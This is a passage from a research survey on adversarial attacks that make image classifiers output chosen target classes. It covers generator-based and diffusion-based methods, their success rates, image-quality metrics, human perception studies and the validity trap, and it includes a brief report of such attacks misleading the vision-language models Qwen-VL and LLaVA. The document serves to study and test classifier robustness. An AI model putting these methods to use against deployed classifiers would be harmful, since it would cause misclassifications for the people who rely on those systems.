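because the worst case is that every other class succeeds 100% of the time. C-GSP's average against its own surrogate was 93.4%, so the lowest of the eight classes must have reached at least 47%.

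The limit for the transferred attacks is below zero, so it is useless. An average of 51.1% would be possible, though unlikely, even if three of the eight targets had failed every time on all six classifiers.

### Dividing ImageNet among twenty generators

C-GSP succeeds less often as its single generator covers more target classes. Yang and colleagues plot the decline without giving exact figures, and attribute it to the limited capacity of a single network. Each class also gets less training. With 32 photographs per step, a class comes up four times per step on average with eight targets, but about once every 31 steps with 1,000.

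They therefore split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 20 groups of 50 and trained a generator for each group. To target a class, an attacker uses the generator for that class's group, so each attack still takes one forward pass.

The groups work better if their classes are dissimilar. To measure similarity, the team compared the weight vectors that the surrogate's last layer uses for each class. They then drew groups with a *determinantal point process*, a way of choosing random subsets that favours variety:

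$$P(S) \propto \det(L_S)$$

L_S is a table of the similarities between the classes in group S. For a group of two classes with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². This gives 0.19 for cat and dog if their similarity is 0.9, and 0.99 for cat and volcano if their similarity is 0.1, so the method is about five times as likely to choose cat and volcano as cat and dog.

In a direct comparison, training on a group of dissimilar classes reached a lower loss than training on a group of similar ones, and the resulting attacks transferred better. This may be because similar classes need similar perturbations, so a training step that improves attacks towards "spaniel" may also make attacks meant for "terrier" produce the label "spaniel". But the method can't keep all similar classes apart, because ImageNet has 130 kinds of canine and 20 groups must therefore contain an average of 6.5 each.

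The 20 generators averaged a 29.1% success rate over 1,000 possible targets on the same six ordinary classifiers, while the best iterative attack in the comparison averaged 2.5%. The drop from 51.1% to 29.1% may not be due only to the added classes, because the 1,000 targets may also be harder on average than the original eight.

This is the broadest test of C-GSP, but it gives the least information about individual classes. It uses 1,000 photographs with one target each, so a class gets about one attempt on average. A tester can't tell from a single attempt whether a class is easy or nearly impossible to reach, and would need hundreds of attempts per class to find the weak ones.

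### Richer descriptions of the target

The list of zeros and a one that C-GSP uses contains no information about what the target looks like. The lists for any two classes are equally far apart, so "spaniel" is as far from "terrier" as from "volcano". The generator has to learn each class's appearance from the surrogate's gradients.

CGNC, from 2024, represents the target class with a text embedding from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Similar classes tend to have similar embeddings, so the generator doesn't have to learn from scratch which classes are alike. CGNC otherwise works much like C-GSP, repeating the embedding across the feature grid.

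Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a single vector loses an object's spatial layout. In their examples, attacks towards "barometer" by C-GSP and CGNC lack the pointer and the scale markings. Their method, 2D-TGAF, uses parts of Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model, to turn the target's name into a small grid of numbers instead of a vector. The generator combines this grid with the photograph's features position by position. During training, 2D-TGAF also blanks out two random blocks of every perturbation, so that the rest has to fool the surrogate without them.

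*Dual-Flow* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as the generator. Six steps of an unmodified Stable Diffusion model move the photograph a quarter of the way towards noise. Six steps of a fine-tuned copy then bring it back, guided by a CLIP embedding of "a photo of a [class name]". Finally, the attacker clips the result to the perturbation budget.

To train the copy, Chen and colleagues estimate the finished picture at each of the six return steps, clip it, and update the copy to raise the surrogate's probability for the target. Each step starts where the previous one ended, as in a real attack. The average transfer rate was 70.8% with this training, but between 14.9% and 46.0% when they added random noise to the path instead. Dual-Flow needs no gradients at attack time, but it runs a large network 12 times for each photograph, while C-GSP runs a much smaller one once.

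The table compares the four methods on the same 1,000 photographs, with eight target classes and a budget of 16. The robust classifiers include two trained on adversarial inputs and four trained on altered or additional pictures. Each entry gives two averages, the first with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the second with ResNet-152.

| Method | How it describes the target | Six ordinary classifiers | Six robust classifiers |
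| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C-GSP | One number per class | 51.1% / 47.0% | 24.3% / 36.0% |
| CGNC | Text embedding | 52.8% / 58.4% | 28.6% / 51.1% |
| 2D-TGAF | Two-dimensional grid | 68.9% / 64.3% | 45.5% / 56.7% |
| Dual-Flow | Text embedding in a diffusion model | 74.0% / 70.8% | 62.8% / 66.9% |

The description of the target accounts for only part of these gains. When Liu and colleagues replaced their grid with CGNC's text embedding and kept everything else, the average for Inception-v3 fell from 68.9% to 62.7%, still about 10 points above CGNC. Replacing their masking with CGNC's lowered the average more, to 59.7%. Dual-Flow and CGNC both use CLIP embeddings but differ by 21 points, so most of that gap must come from the generator and its training.

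Results for the same attack also vary between papers. TTP, a single-target method, averages 46.0% in Yang and colleagues' tests and 31.1% in Chen and colleagues'. On one adversarially trained classifier, C-GSP scores 32.2% in its own paper and 18.0% in the two later papers. Different settings, such as the blurring, could explain some of this, but differences of 14 or 15 points are as large as many of the gains in the table.

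Neither of the 2025 papers reports success rates for each target class, but their averages against the surrogate give a minimum for the worst class, by the same calculation as before. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 2D-TGAF averaged 98.2%, so its worst class reached at least 85%. Dual-Flow averaged 90.1%, so its worst class could be as low as 21%. Dual-Flow has the highest transfer rates in the table but the weakest guarantee that it reaches every target. All the papers use the same eight classes, so some of the progress may be specific to those classes.

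### Classes the generator never trained on

In all of these methods, the attacker chooses the target classes before training. *Any Target Can be Offense* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction with *GAKer*, a generator that takes an example photograph of the target. To aim an attack at "volcano", the attacker gives *GAKer* a picture of a volcano.

GAKer uses a copy of the surrogate without its last layer to turn the example into a list of features, then inserts them at several points in the generator. Training minimises

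$$D\big(F(x'),\, F(x_t)\big) + 0.5\, D\big(F(x' - x),\, F(x_t)\big)$$

where x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, x_t is the example, F gives the surrogate's features, and D is one minus the cosine similarity. The first term makes the altered photograph resemble the example in the surrogate's features, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone. Neither term contains a class label, so the attacker can use an example from any class.

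Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, attacks on ResNet-50 itself reached the unseen target class 41.7% of the time. (The paper's text gives this as a transfer rate on VGG-19, but its table shows that it is the white-box rate.) Transferred attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time on VGG-19, 23.1% on ResNet-152, 5.9% on Inception-v3 and 1.4% on ViT.

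C-GSP reached the unseen targets 0.05% of the time, no better than chance, because its weights for an unseen class never receive a gradient.

GAKer was still much better on classes it had trained on, reaching them 96.6% of the time on the surrogate. Training on more classes narrows this gap. The success rate on unseen classes was low with 10 or 50 known classes, but with 500, the white-box rate reached 49.45% on the other 500. Sun and colleagues chose 200 because they judged that further improvement wasn't worth the longer training. The 41.7% rate for 200 known classes and the 49.45% rate for 500 come from different sets of unseen classes, so the comparison is only approximate.

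They also found that dissimilar classes make a better training set. Their procedure starts with a random class and repeatedly adds the class that is least similar, on average, to those already chosen. Choosing classes this way instead of at random raised the rate of transfer from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 by 16.5 percentage points.

However, this gain was on the known classes, so it doesn't show that dissimilar training classes help with unseen ones. Changing the training set also changes the targets in the test, so some of the gain could come from classes that are easier to reach because they have few close neighbours.

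GAKer's paper is unusual in plotting the success rate for each of the 800 unseen classes. It reports that most classes exceed 50% but some "are hardly attacked". If at least half of the classes exceed 50% and the overall average is 41.7%, the rest must average less than about 33%. A tester who needs full coverage could use such a plot to find the classes with low success rates and add them to the training set.

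The attacks also worked on Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. When Sun and colleagues asked whether the unseen target was in the altered photograph, the models answered "yes" 52.6% and 56.5% of the time, compared with 7% to 8% for unaltered photographs. These rates aren't comparable with the others because a yes-or-no question is an easier test than a choice among 1,000 classes.

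### Unseen by the generator, but not by the surrogate

In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) object that GAKer's unseen classes are new only to the generator. The surrogate, which GAKer uses to extract features from the example, was trained on those classes. They argue that this explains much of GAKer's success.

Their generator, CD-MTA, has its own encoder for both the photograph and the example, so it doesn't need the surrogate after training. During training, it compares the two pictures using an intermediate layer of the surrogate, where the features still form a 14 by 14 grid and depend less on the surrogate's list of classes than the final features do. The generator also preserves the position of the example's features when it inserts them, so a shape in the top left of the example affects the top left of the perturbation.

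Gonçalves and colleagues used the same split of 200 known and 800 unseen classes. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the white-box success rates on the unseen classes were:

| Method | How it describes the target | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-GSP | One number per class | 0.08% |
| CGNC | Text embedding | 3.70% |
| GAKer | Example photograph | 43.25% |
| CD-MTA | Example photograph | 62.94% |

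CGNC's rate is low even though a text embedding describes an unseen class. Apparently the generator learns to use the particular embeddings it trains on, and this doesn't carry over well to new ones.

CD-MTA's transfer rates ranged from 4.1% on Inception-v3 to 41.5% on an EfficientNet. On two transformers, ViT and DeiT, it reached 5.68% and 12.13%, compared with 0.51% and 2.55% for GAKer. The paper's table understates this lead because it mistakenly lists 2.28% and 10.20% for GAKer, which in Sun and colleagues' results are the figures for CLIP and for the average over all classifiers.

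These results are averages over the 800 classes. The average could be 62.94% even if every attack aimed at 296 of those classes had failed, so it doesn't show that CD-MTA can reach any class on request.

The 800 classes still influenced CD-MTA's training because the surrogate had learned its intermediate features from all of ImageNet, so other datasets are a stricter test. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, CD-MTA's attacks reached the target 12.0% of the time on average for classifiers of bird species, 16.5% for aircraft models and 15.6% for car models. GAKer did not exceed 1.6% on any of these classifiers. CD-MTA can therefore target some classes that neither the generator nor the surrogate has learned, but most attempts fail.

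On CIFAR-10, CD-MTA reached the target class between 9.0% and 13.1% of the time, depending on the surrogate. This may be no better than chance, since classifier outputs that don't depend on the requested class would still match it 10% of the time if all ten classes were requested equally often.

### Is a shared generator weaker on each class?

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, argue that a single generator has too little capacity to cover many classes, and that training enough generators for all of ImageNet takes too much time and storage. If they are right, a tester who uses a shared generator will have a lower success rate on every class than one who trains a separate generator for each.

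Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. They took shared CGNC and Dual-Flow generators and compared them with copies fine-tuned for a single target. These are the average transfer rates over eight target classes and six ordinary classifiers:

| Method | Surrogate | Shared generator | One copy per class | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CGNC | Inception-v3 | 52.8% | 70.0% | 17.2 points |
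| CGNC | ResNet-152 | 58.4% | 68.8% | 10.4 points |
| Dual-Flow | Inception-v3 | 74.0% | 76.8% | 2.8 points |
| Dual-Flow | ResNet-152 | 70.8% | 73.2% | 2.4 points |

(For the last single-class average, the paper prints 76.1%, but the six rates it is based on average 73.2%.)

The shared CGNC generator is clearly weaker than its single-class copies, while the shared Dual-Flow generator loses very little. This fits the idea that capacity matters, since Dual-Flow starts from a much larger pretrained model. But the single-class copies also had extra training (10,000 more steps each for Dual-Flow) and used random masking, which the shared Dual-Flow generator didn't. Some of the difference may come from those changes. The test also covers only eight targets, so it can't show how much Dual-Flow would lose with 1,000.

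Sun and colleagues compared GAKer, a generator trained on 200 classes, with ten separate TTP generators on the same ten targets. They also ran SU, an iterative attack with 300 steps, on the known classes. The averages cover eight classifiers, including the surrogate.

| Surrogate | SU, known classes | C-GSP, 200 classes | GAKer, 200 classes | GAKer, ten of the classes | TTP, the same ten classes |
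| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9% | 42.0% | 58.7% | 65.4% | 58.5% |
| VGG-19 | 22.5% | 24.7% | 26.2% | 25.5% | 37.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 40.3% | 37.4% | 50.7% | 59.4% | 64.9% |

The single-class generators did better than the shared one with two of the three surrogates, by 11.5 and 5.4 points, and worse with ResNet-50, by 6.9. So a shared generator is often, but not always, weaker on each class, and the choice of surrogate can matter more than whether classes share a generator. GAKer did better than the iterative attack with all three surrogates, while C-GSP did worse than that attack with two.

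Iterative attacks have improved since then. Zeng and colleagues' attack divides the image into 16 blocks. At each step, it pushes each of nine randomly chosen blocks, as well as the whole image, towards the target class. Different classifiers often rely on different parts of an image to recognize the target, so adding its features in many places makes the attack more likely to transfer.

They added this technique to six existing attacks and gave each photograph a random target class. CFM, the strongest of the six, improved on average from 60.9% to 69.8% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and from 12.7% to 26.8% with Inception-v3.

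The 20 C-GSP generators also used Inception-v3 and random targets, so they can be roughly compared with the improved CFM attack. On VGG-16, the generators succeeded 26.6% of the time and CFM 25.6%. On DenseNets, the rates were 26.8% and 40.3%, though the two papers used different versions of the network. In the 2021 comparison, the best iterative attack averaged only 2.5%, so C-GSP has since lost most of its large lead. Some of the newer generators may well be ahead again, but their results are for eight fixed targets instead of random ones.

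### When a shared generator pays off

The main argument for a shared generator is now that it needs less computation to produce each adversarial input. Zeng and colleagues' attack takes 200 steps with ten pictures in each, which makes 2,000 gradient computations per input, while a C-GSP generator needs one forward pass.

Sun and colleagues estimated the training time for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on one graphics card, assuming that the attacker adds 200 classes at a time:

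| Method | Training needed | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTP | 1,000 generators | 13,100 |
| C-GSP | Five rounds of 200 classes | 370 |
| GAKer | One round of 200 classes | 132 |

TTP would take about a year and a half. GAKer has the lowest total training time because it trains on only 200 classes. Its success rate on the other 800, which it treats as unseen, is less than half its rate on those 200. Training it on all five groups of 200 would take 660 hours, which is longer than C-GSP takes.

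These figures also show roughly how many attacks a tester must run before a shared generator saves time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, C-GSP took 15 milliseconds per photograph and the 300-step Logit attack took 3,900, so C-GSP saved about 3.9 seconds each time. At that rate, it saves enough time to make up for 370 hours of training after about 340,000 attacks, or 340 for each of the 1,000 classes. The two papers may have used different hardware, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. For single-class TTP generators, the same calculation gives about 12 million attacks.

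A tester who wants a few examples for each class would therefore do better with an iterative attack. But measuring each class's success rate to within a few percentage points takes hundreds of attempts per class, and at that scale a shared generator starts to save time.

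## What is traded between realism and attack success?

Most of the attacks in the previous section change no pixel by more than 16 brightness steps, so an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Without that limit, an attacker can fool classifiers more often but may ruin the picture. A high success rate then means little unless someone also checks whether the picture looks realistic and what it shows.

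### Three meanings of realism

Papers on adversarial inputs use "realism" for three different properties:

- *Closeness* is how little a picture differs from a particular original.
- *Resemblance* is how much it looks like the real data, such as ordinary photographs.
- Validity is whether people see the intended class in it.

A photograph of a different cat is valid and resembles real data, but it isn't close to the original. A cat photograph covered in static is valid but doesn't look like an ordinary photograph. Altering a few pixels can turn a 1 into a 7, and the resulting image is close to the original but no longer valid.

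Researchers usually measure closeness and resemblance with automated scores. *SSIM* compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures in small windows, and identical pictures score 1. Researchers often compute it on greyscale versions of the pictures, so it can miss a change of colour, and the score drops even if an object has only shifted position. *LPIPS* passes both pictures through a trained network and measures the distance between their features, so identical pictures score 0. It matches human judgements better than pixel comparisons do, but adversarial inputs can fool the network it relies on.

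*FID* compares two sets of pictures by the average and spread of their features in a trained network, and lower is better. With a single feature, it would be

$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

where μ is the average of the feature in each set and σ its standard deviation. FID needs no original for each picture, but it describes the whole set, so a few terrible pictures can go unnoticed.

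None of these scores measures validity. Suppose a tester requests 500 cats and 500 dogs, and the generator produces perfect photographs but swaps the two classes. The FID is as good as if every picture showed the requested animal. The victim labels all 1,000 pictures correctly, but an automatic count that compares those labels with the requested classes records 1,000 successful attacks.

### A GAN trained on finished attacks

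In the master's thesis *Balancing Image Quality and Attack Effectiveness in Computer Vision*, Areia (2025) trained GANs on images that existing attacks had already altered. Areia used four attacks, each at five strengths. One takes a single gradient step, and the other three compute universal perturbations. The original photographs came from Imagewoof, a subset of ImageNet containing ten dog breeds, and the tests used five classifiers.

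The first version was a standard convolutional GAN with an added encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers. It fooled a classifier up to 91.21% of the time, but its pictures were poor. A classifier choosing at random among ten breeds would be wrong 90% of the time, so pictures with no recognisable content could achieve about the same rate.

Areia then built MOSA-GAN, which treats attack success and picture quality as separate objectives and balances them using *hypervolume*. In its general form, this method sets a worst acceptable value η for the losses ℓ and maximises the product of the margins below it:

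$$\prod_k (\eta - \ell_k)$$

If η is 1, losses of 0.5 and 0.5 give a product of 0.25, while losses of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.16. Both pairs have the same sum. The product therefore discourages a generator from fooling the classifier at the expense of the picture's realism.

MOSA-GAN reached a fooling rate of 89.63%, with LPIPS as low as 0.23 and FID as low as 0.25. If the same run produced all three figures, improving the image quality lowered the fooling rate by less than two percentage points. But each figure is a best value, so they may come from different settings. The FID also seems to be on a different scale from the usual one, on which the attacks below score between about 45 and 72.

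Defences slightly reduced the fooling rate. Their effect on quality is unclear because the thesis's English abstract mentions a minor deterioration in one scenario, while the Portuguese abstract describes one scenario as preserving quality better.

The thesis's main measures don't show how predictions are spread across classes. Universal perturbations tend to push predictions toward a few classes, and a GAN trained on them is likely to do the same, however realistic its images look.

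### Steering each step of a diffusion model

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use an existing diffusion model and need no further training. The model draws the intended class as usual, but after each denoising step the attacker also changes the unfinished picture x:

$$x \leftarrow x + s\,\sigma^2\, \nabla_x \log f_t(x)$$

f_t is the probability the victim classifier assigns to the target class t, σ² is the variance of the noise at that step, and s is the steering strength. The denoising step pulls the picture towards the intended class, while the added term pulls it towards the target. When the picture is finished, the attacker adjusts the starting noise in favour of the target and repeats the process. The experiments used three cycles of 1,000 steps each, which takes much more computation than a generator's single forward pass.

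The attacker can also supply a real photograph. ScoreAdv finds the regions of the photograph that matter most to the victim's recognition of the true class and blends them into the generated image at every step, which helps keep the original object intact.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv's attacks succeeded 97.6% of the time on the surrogate and 51.2% of the time on average on nine other classifiers. Its images had an FID of 44.9 and an LPIPS of 0.124, the best in the quality comparison. AdvDiff, its closest rival, averaged 49.7% on the same nine classifiers but is missing from the quality comparison, so we can't tell which of the two offers the better trade between realism and attack success.

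Huang and Tang describe these as targeted attacks, but the table may count any wrong answer as a success. That could explain why ordinary projected gradient descent transferred 23.8% of the time in the same test, while the targeted iterative attack in Yang and colleagues' tests succeeded only about 3% of the time. Steering more strongly, or over more steps, raised ScoreAdv's success rate but made its pictures worse.

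### Treating closeness as a separate task

An attacker could instead train for success and closeness together, but the two goals conflict. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried a joint loss in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* and found that weighting closeness more heavily raised SSIM but lowered the success rate. When the weight is small, the attack can succeed by damaging the picture, a form of *reward hacking*.

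The APA method first fine-tunes a small set of extra weights until the diffusion model can reproduce the original photograph even from disturbed noise. It then keeps those weights and uses a surrogate's gradients to alter the noise. A variant alters the numerical form of the text description that guides the model, instead of the noise.

The table gives average success on nine classifiers other than the surrogate, ResNet-50. cAdv and NCF recolour parts of a photograph, and ACA is an earlier diffusion-based attack.

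| Attack | Success | LPIPS | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cAdv | 32.0% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| NCF | 41.9% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ACA | 59.5% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| APA, altered noise | 88.0% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| APA, altered description | 62.1% | 0.09 | 0.82 |

APA with altered noise beats ACA on all three measures, so a better method can improve both success and closeness. The trade-off remains between the two versions of APA, as the one that produces closer pictures has a success rate 26 points lower.

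These rates include the classifiers' ordinary errors, which averaged 6.8% on unaltered photographs. Passing photographs through the fine-tuned model without attacking them raised the error rate only to 7.6%, so nearly all of the later errors come from the attack rather than from poor reconstruction.

### Changing only a few steps

In *TAIGen*, Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) add noise to a photograph and let a diffusion model remove it. They insert perturbations at only a few of the denoising steps, around the one where they expect small changes to most influence the final picture. A heatmap of the diffusion model's attention determines where the perturbations go in the red channel, and a heatmap from a classifier determines where they go in the green and blue channels.

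A test on celebrity faces, in which the attacked classifier predicted gender, shows the trade-off most clearly. *PSNR* measures the average squared change to a pixel on a logarithmic scale, and a higher value means the altered picture is closer to the original.

| Steps attacked, out of 100 | Success | PSNR | SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 99.7% | 28.4 dB | 0.83 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 29.2 dB | 0.84 |
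| 3 | 77.8% | 30.8 dB | 0.87 |
| 1 | 37.8% | 31.5 dB | 0.88 |
| None | – | 32.2 dB | 0.89 |

According to the paper's abstract, PSNR is above 30 dB on every dataset, but it is lower in the two settings where the attack almost always succeeds. The one-step attack had a perturbation limit of 8 brightness levels, while the others had a limit of 4, so they differ in more than the number of attacked steps.

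Those limits can't apply to the finished pictures. If no pixel had changed by more than 4 steps from the original, the PSNR would be at least 36 dB. The pictures' actual PSNR is 28.4 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 10 steps. Much of that change comes from the diffusion model, since even a reconstruction with no attack scores only 32.2 dB.

This victim classifier has only two classes, so every successful attack on a given face produces the same wrong class. The test therefore can't show how the trade between realism and attack success changes when an attacker needs to reach many classes.

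### Using the victim's own scores

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026; not the Dual-Flow team) needs neither a surrogate nor the victim's gradients. It adds some noise to a photograph and removes it in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, it tests small changes to the unfinished picture and uses the victim's probabilities to choose which direction to change it in.

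They also tried two kinds of guidance. *Adaptive-target guidance* steers the diffusion model towards the class the victim currently ranks second. *Target-search guidance* searches for a small change to the numerical description of the original class that makes the victim more likely to fail.

The table shows the average accuracy of eleven victim models after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The results are for the most effective of the paper's six search methods.

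| Pictures | Queries per picture | Victims' accuracy | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered photographs | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| No guidance | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Towards the runner-up, moderate | 725 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| Towards the runner-up, strong | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |
| Search near the original description | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| APA, transferred from surrogates | None | 17.7% | 72.0 |

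Real photographs have an FID of 57.8 in this test, which is the baseline for judging the attacks. The unguided attack removed 77 points of accuracy and raised FID by only 1.8. Strong guidance towards the runner-up class removed another 6 points but added 7.8 to FID, a far larger increase for each point of accuracy removed.

Chen and colleagues also adapted Na and colleagues' attack, which gradually moves a misclassified picture closer to the original. Increasing the number of queries from 360 to 7,200 improved the attack's FID from 67.5 to 60.9, but it also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 37.9% to 45.2%. The pictures ended up so close to the boundary between classes that rounding their pixel values to whole numbers when saving them often restored the correct label.

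The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two attacks. APA had a better LPIPS than ACA in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, but a worse FID here (72.0 compared with 64.8). The settings differ, but the sample pictures also suggest a reason. ACA redraws scenes and even inserts an extra aircraft, so it seems to lose more closeness to the original image. APA keeps the layout but leaves scribble-like marks, which seem to make its images look less like real ones.

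### Do people notice?

*SCOOTER* tested six attacks with 346 people. It recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, using filters to exclude people who reported colour blindness or weak English. Participants then had to read five colour-vision images correctly and spot the altered picture in at least five of six pairs.

Participants who passed the colour test rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones on a scale from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". The team discarded the ratings of anyone who failed two or more of six attention checks. In the first experiment, 74 of the 128 people invited gave usable ratings. Seventeen failed the colour test even though the recruitment filter should have excluded them.

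An ordinary statistical test checks for a difference between two groups, but a study with too few people can easily miss one. *SCOOTER* therefore required positive evidence that the average ratings of real and attacked pictures were within 0.2 points of each other. Real photographs averaged 0.92 in the first experiment, so attacked pictures would have needed an average between 0.72 and 1.12, with enough data to rule out a larger gap.

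None of the six attacks passed. Three change colours (SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF), and three use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). Using diffusion models did not make the changes imperceptible, although the team had expected more sophisticated attacks to be more convincing.

This result concerns average suspicion, so people may still miss some attacked pictures. The test was also hard on the attacks because participants knew that some pictures were altered, and the target classifier was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations. Fooling it probably took larger changes than fooling an ordinary classifier would.

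Automated scores would have given a more mixed impression of the same attacks. These LPIPS and SSIM values come from the comparisons by Jiang and colleagues and Huang and Tang:

| Attack | Jiang: LPIPS | Jiang: SSIM | Huang and Tang: LPIPS | Huang and Tang: SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SemanticAdv | 0.43 | 0.79 | – | – |
| cAdv | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| NCF | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
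| DiffAttack | – | – | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| ACA | 0.37 | 0.61 | – | – |

Judged by its SSIM of 0.98, cAdv barely changes a picture, yet it failed the human test. Its SSIM in the other paper is only 0.71, so the metric also depends heavily on the settings. An automatic aesthetic score was even more misleading. In Jiang and colleagues' test, ACA's pictures scored 5.38, higher than the original photographs at 4.99.

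*SCOOTER* also used GPT-4o, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, to rate the images. GPT-4o consistently flagged the altered pictures for four of the six attacks. The paper recommends it as a preliminary screen, which makes sense if testers reject attacks whose pictures it consistently flags and run a human test on the rest.

Participants judged only whether a picture had been modified, so their ratings measure resemblance but not validity. A picture could pass as unmodified and still show the wrong class.

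### The validity trap

A targeted attack can count as a success without fooling the classifier if it actually draws the target class, like the earlier generator that draws an 8 when asked for a 3. Diffusion-based attacks are particularly prone to this *validity trap* because people also use the same kind of steering to generate images of a chosen class.

Suppose the intended class is cat and the target is dog. A steered diffusion model roughly favours pictures with a high value of

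$$\log p(x \mid \text{cat}) + s \log f_{\text{dog}}(x)$$

The first term is high for typical pictures of cats, and the second is high when the victim predicts "dog". This invented example scores three possible pictures at different steering strengths:

| Picture | log p(x) as a cat | Victim's probability of "dog" | Score, s = 0.5 | Score, s = 2 | Score, s = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
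| Typical cat | −1 | 0.01 | **−3.3** | −10.2 | −93.1 |
| Cat with misleading fur | −4 | 0.60 | −4.3 | **−5.0** | −14.2 |
| Real dog | −9 | 0.99 | −9.0 | −9.0 | **−9.2** |

With weak steering, the typical cat scores highest and the attack fails. With moderate steering, the cat with misleading fur scores highest, which is a genuine adversarial input. With strong steering, the model draws a dog. An automatic count includes both the misleading cat and the dog as successes, although the dog is a false success and has the higher confidence.

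Chen and colleagues found signs of this in their own method and warn that strong guidance towards the runner-up class can introduce features of that class. They designed target-search guidance to limit the problem. FID doesn't measure how often a picture changed completely into the other class, and the main paper includes no human labelling test.

A tester can correct the success rate by multiplying it by the share of successful pictures that are valid, meaning that people still see the intended class in them. If weak steering succeeds 60% of the time and 95% of those pictures are valid, the corrected rate is 57%. If strong steering succeeds 90% of the time but only half of those pictures are valid, the corrected rate is 45%, which is lower than for weak steering even though the reported rate is higher.

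Testing the pictures on other classifiers doesn't filter out false successes. Every accurate classifier will label a picture of a real dog "dog", so these pictures raise the transfer rate too. The problem gets worse as the victim classifier improves. A classifier that never makes mistakes answers "dog" only when it is shown a dog, so every reported success against it is false.

Photographs with several objects create a subtler version of this problem. If an attack adds a dog beside the cat, both labels are reasonable, so the victim has made no clear mistake. *SCOOTER* excludes such cases by defining an adversarial input as one whose original has exactly one correct label. It also uses only photographs that contain a single ImageNet object and that the victim labelled correctly.

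Those precautions apply to the original, so the tester still has to check the finished picture. With ten classes, people can choose the label from a list, as in Song and colleagues' test. With 1,000, it is easier to ask them whether the picture shows the intended class, and then whether it shows the class the classifier predicted. The attack has clearly succeeded if they answer "yes" and then "no". Two "yes" answers mean the picture is ambiguous, and two "no" answers mean it shows neither class.

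### What does wider coverage cost?

To cover every class, an attacker has to make the classifier assign many pictures to classes it ranks far below the nearest wrong one. This could require more visible changes to the pictures.

The evidence supports part of this claim. In tests by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, reaching a chosen class generally took a larger change than an untargeted attack, with the squared change up to about 6.5 times as large.

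These studies did not test whether people would notice the difference. A ratio of 6.5 in squared change means the targeted perturbation is about 2.5 times as large as the untargeted one. If the untargeted attack changes a typical pixel by half a brightness step, the targeted attack changes it by about 1.3 steps, and both changes are probably invisible. But the same ratio could ruin the picture if the untargeted change is already barely visible.

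The diffusion studies don't settle this, because their quality comparisons average over all the classes. Chen and colleagues come closest. In their study, steering towards the runner-up, the wrong class that the victim ranks highest, raised FID by between 2.1 and 9.3 across six search methods. This shows that steering towards even a near class reduces realism, but not how quickly realism falls as the target class becomes more distant.

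Song and colleagues reported validity for untargeted attacks only by intended digit, so their rates don't show which predicted classes are hardest to reach with a valid image.

Success could be easier to judge when the target class is distant. A small change might make one breed of spaniel look like another, leaving people unsure of the correct label. If the victim labels a spaniel "volcano", the error is much clearer, because few changes short of drawing a volcano would make that label reasonable. Wider coverage might therefore cause more visible damage to images but leave fewer labels ambiguous.

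An attacker can get wide class coverage by giving up validity altogether, as Nguyen and colleagues did with fooling images. Untargeted attacks on large generators can also sacrifice a lot of realism without aiming for coverage, as the BigGAN trial showed. A useful comparison therefore has to hold validity fixed and measure how the success rate varies across target classes.

Such a comparison would be expensive for ImageNet. *SCOOTER* collected 17,300 ratings of attacked pictures, or about three per class for each attack. It recommends around 50 participants per test, each paid £9 an hour for about 18 minutes. Repeating that test for each of 1,000 target classes would cost about £135,000 in basic pay, compared with about £1,350 for ten classes.

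## What does class coverage give a defender?

Defenders generate adversarial inputs mainly to test a classifier before deployment, to train a detector that recognises attacks, and to retrain the classifier so that it resists them. If the attacks never reach a class, the tester doesn't find out that other pictures can be mistaken for it, the detector has no examples of such attacks to learn from, and retraining does little to help the classifier resist them.

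### Searching for failures before deployment

*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers with a *conditional variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the decoder redraws the picture from that list and a class label. Because the decoder receives the class separately, the numbers mostly describe properties that pictures of any class can have, such as brightness, size and blur. Training also keeps the lists close to a standard normal distribution, so a list drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes to a plausible picture. The *latent space* is the set of all possible lists.

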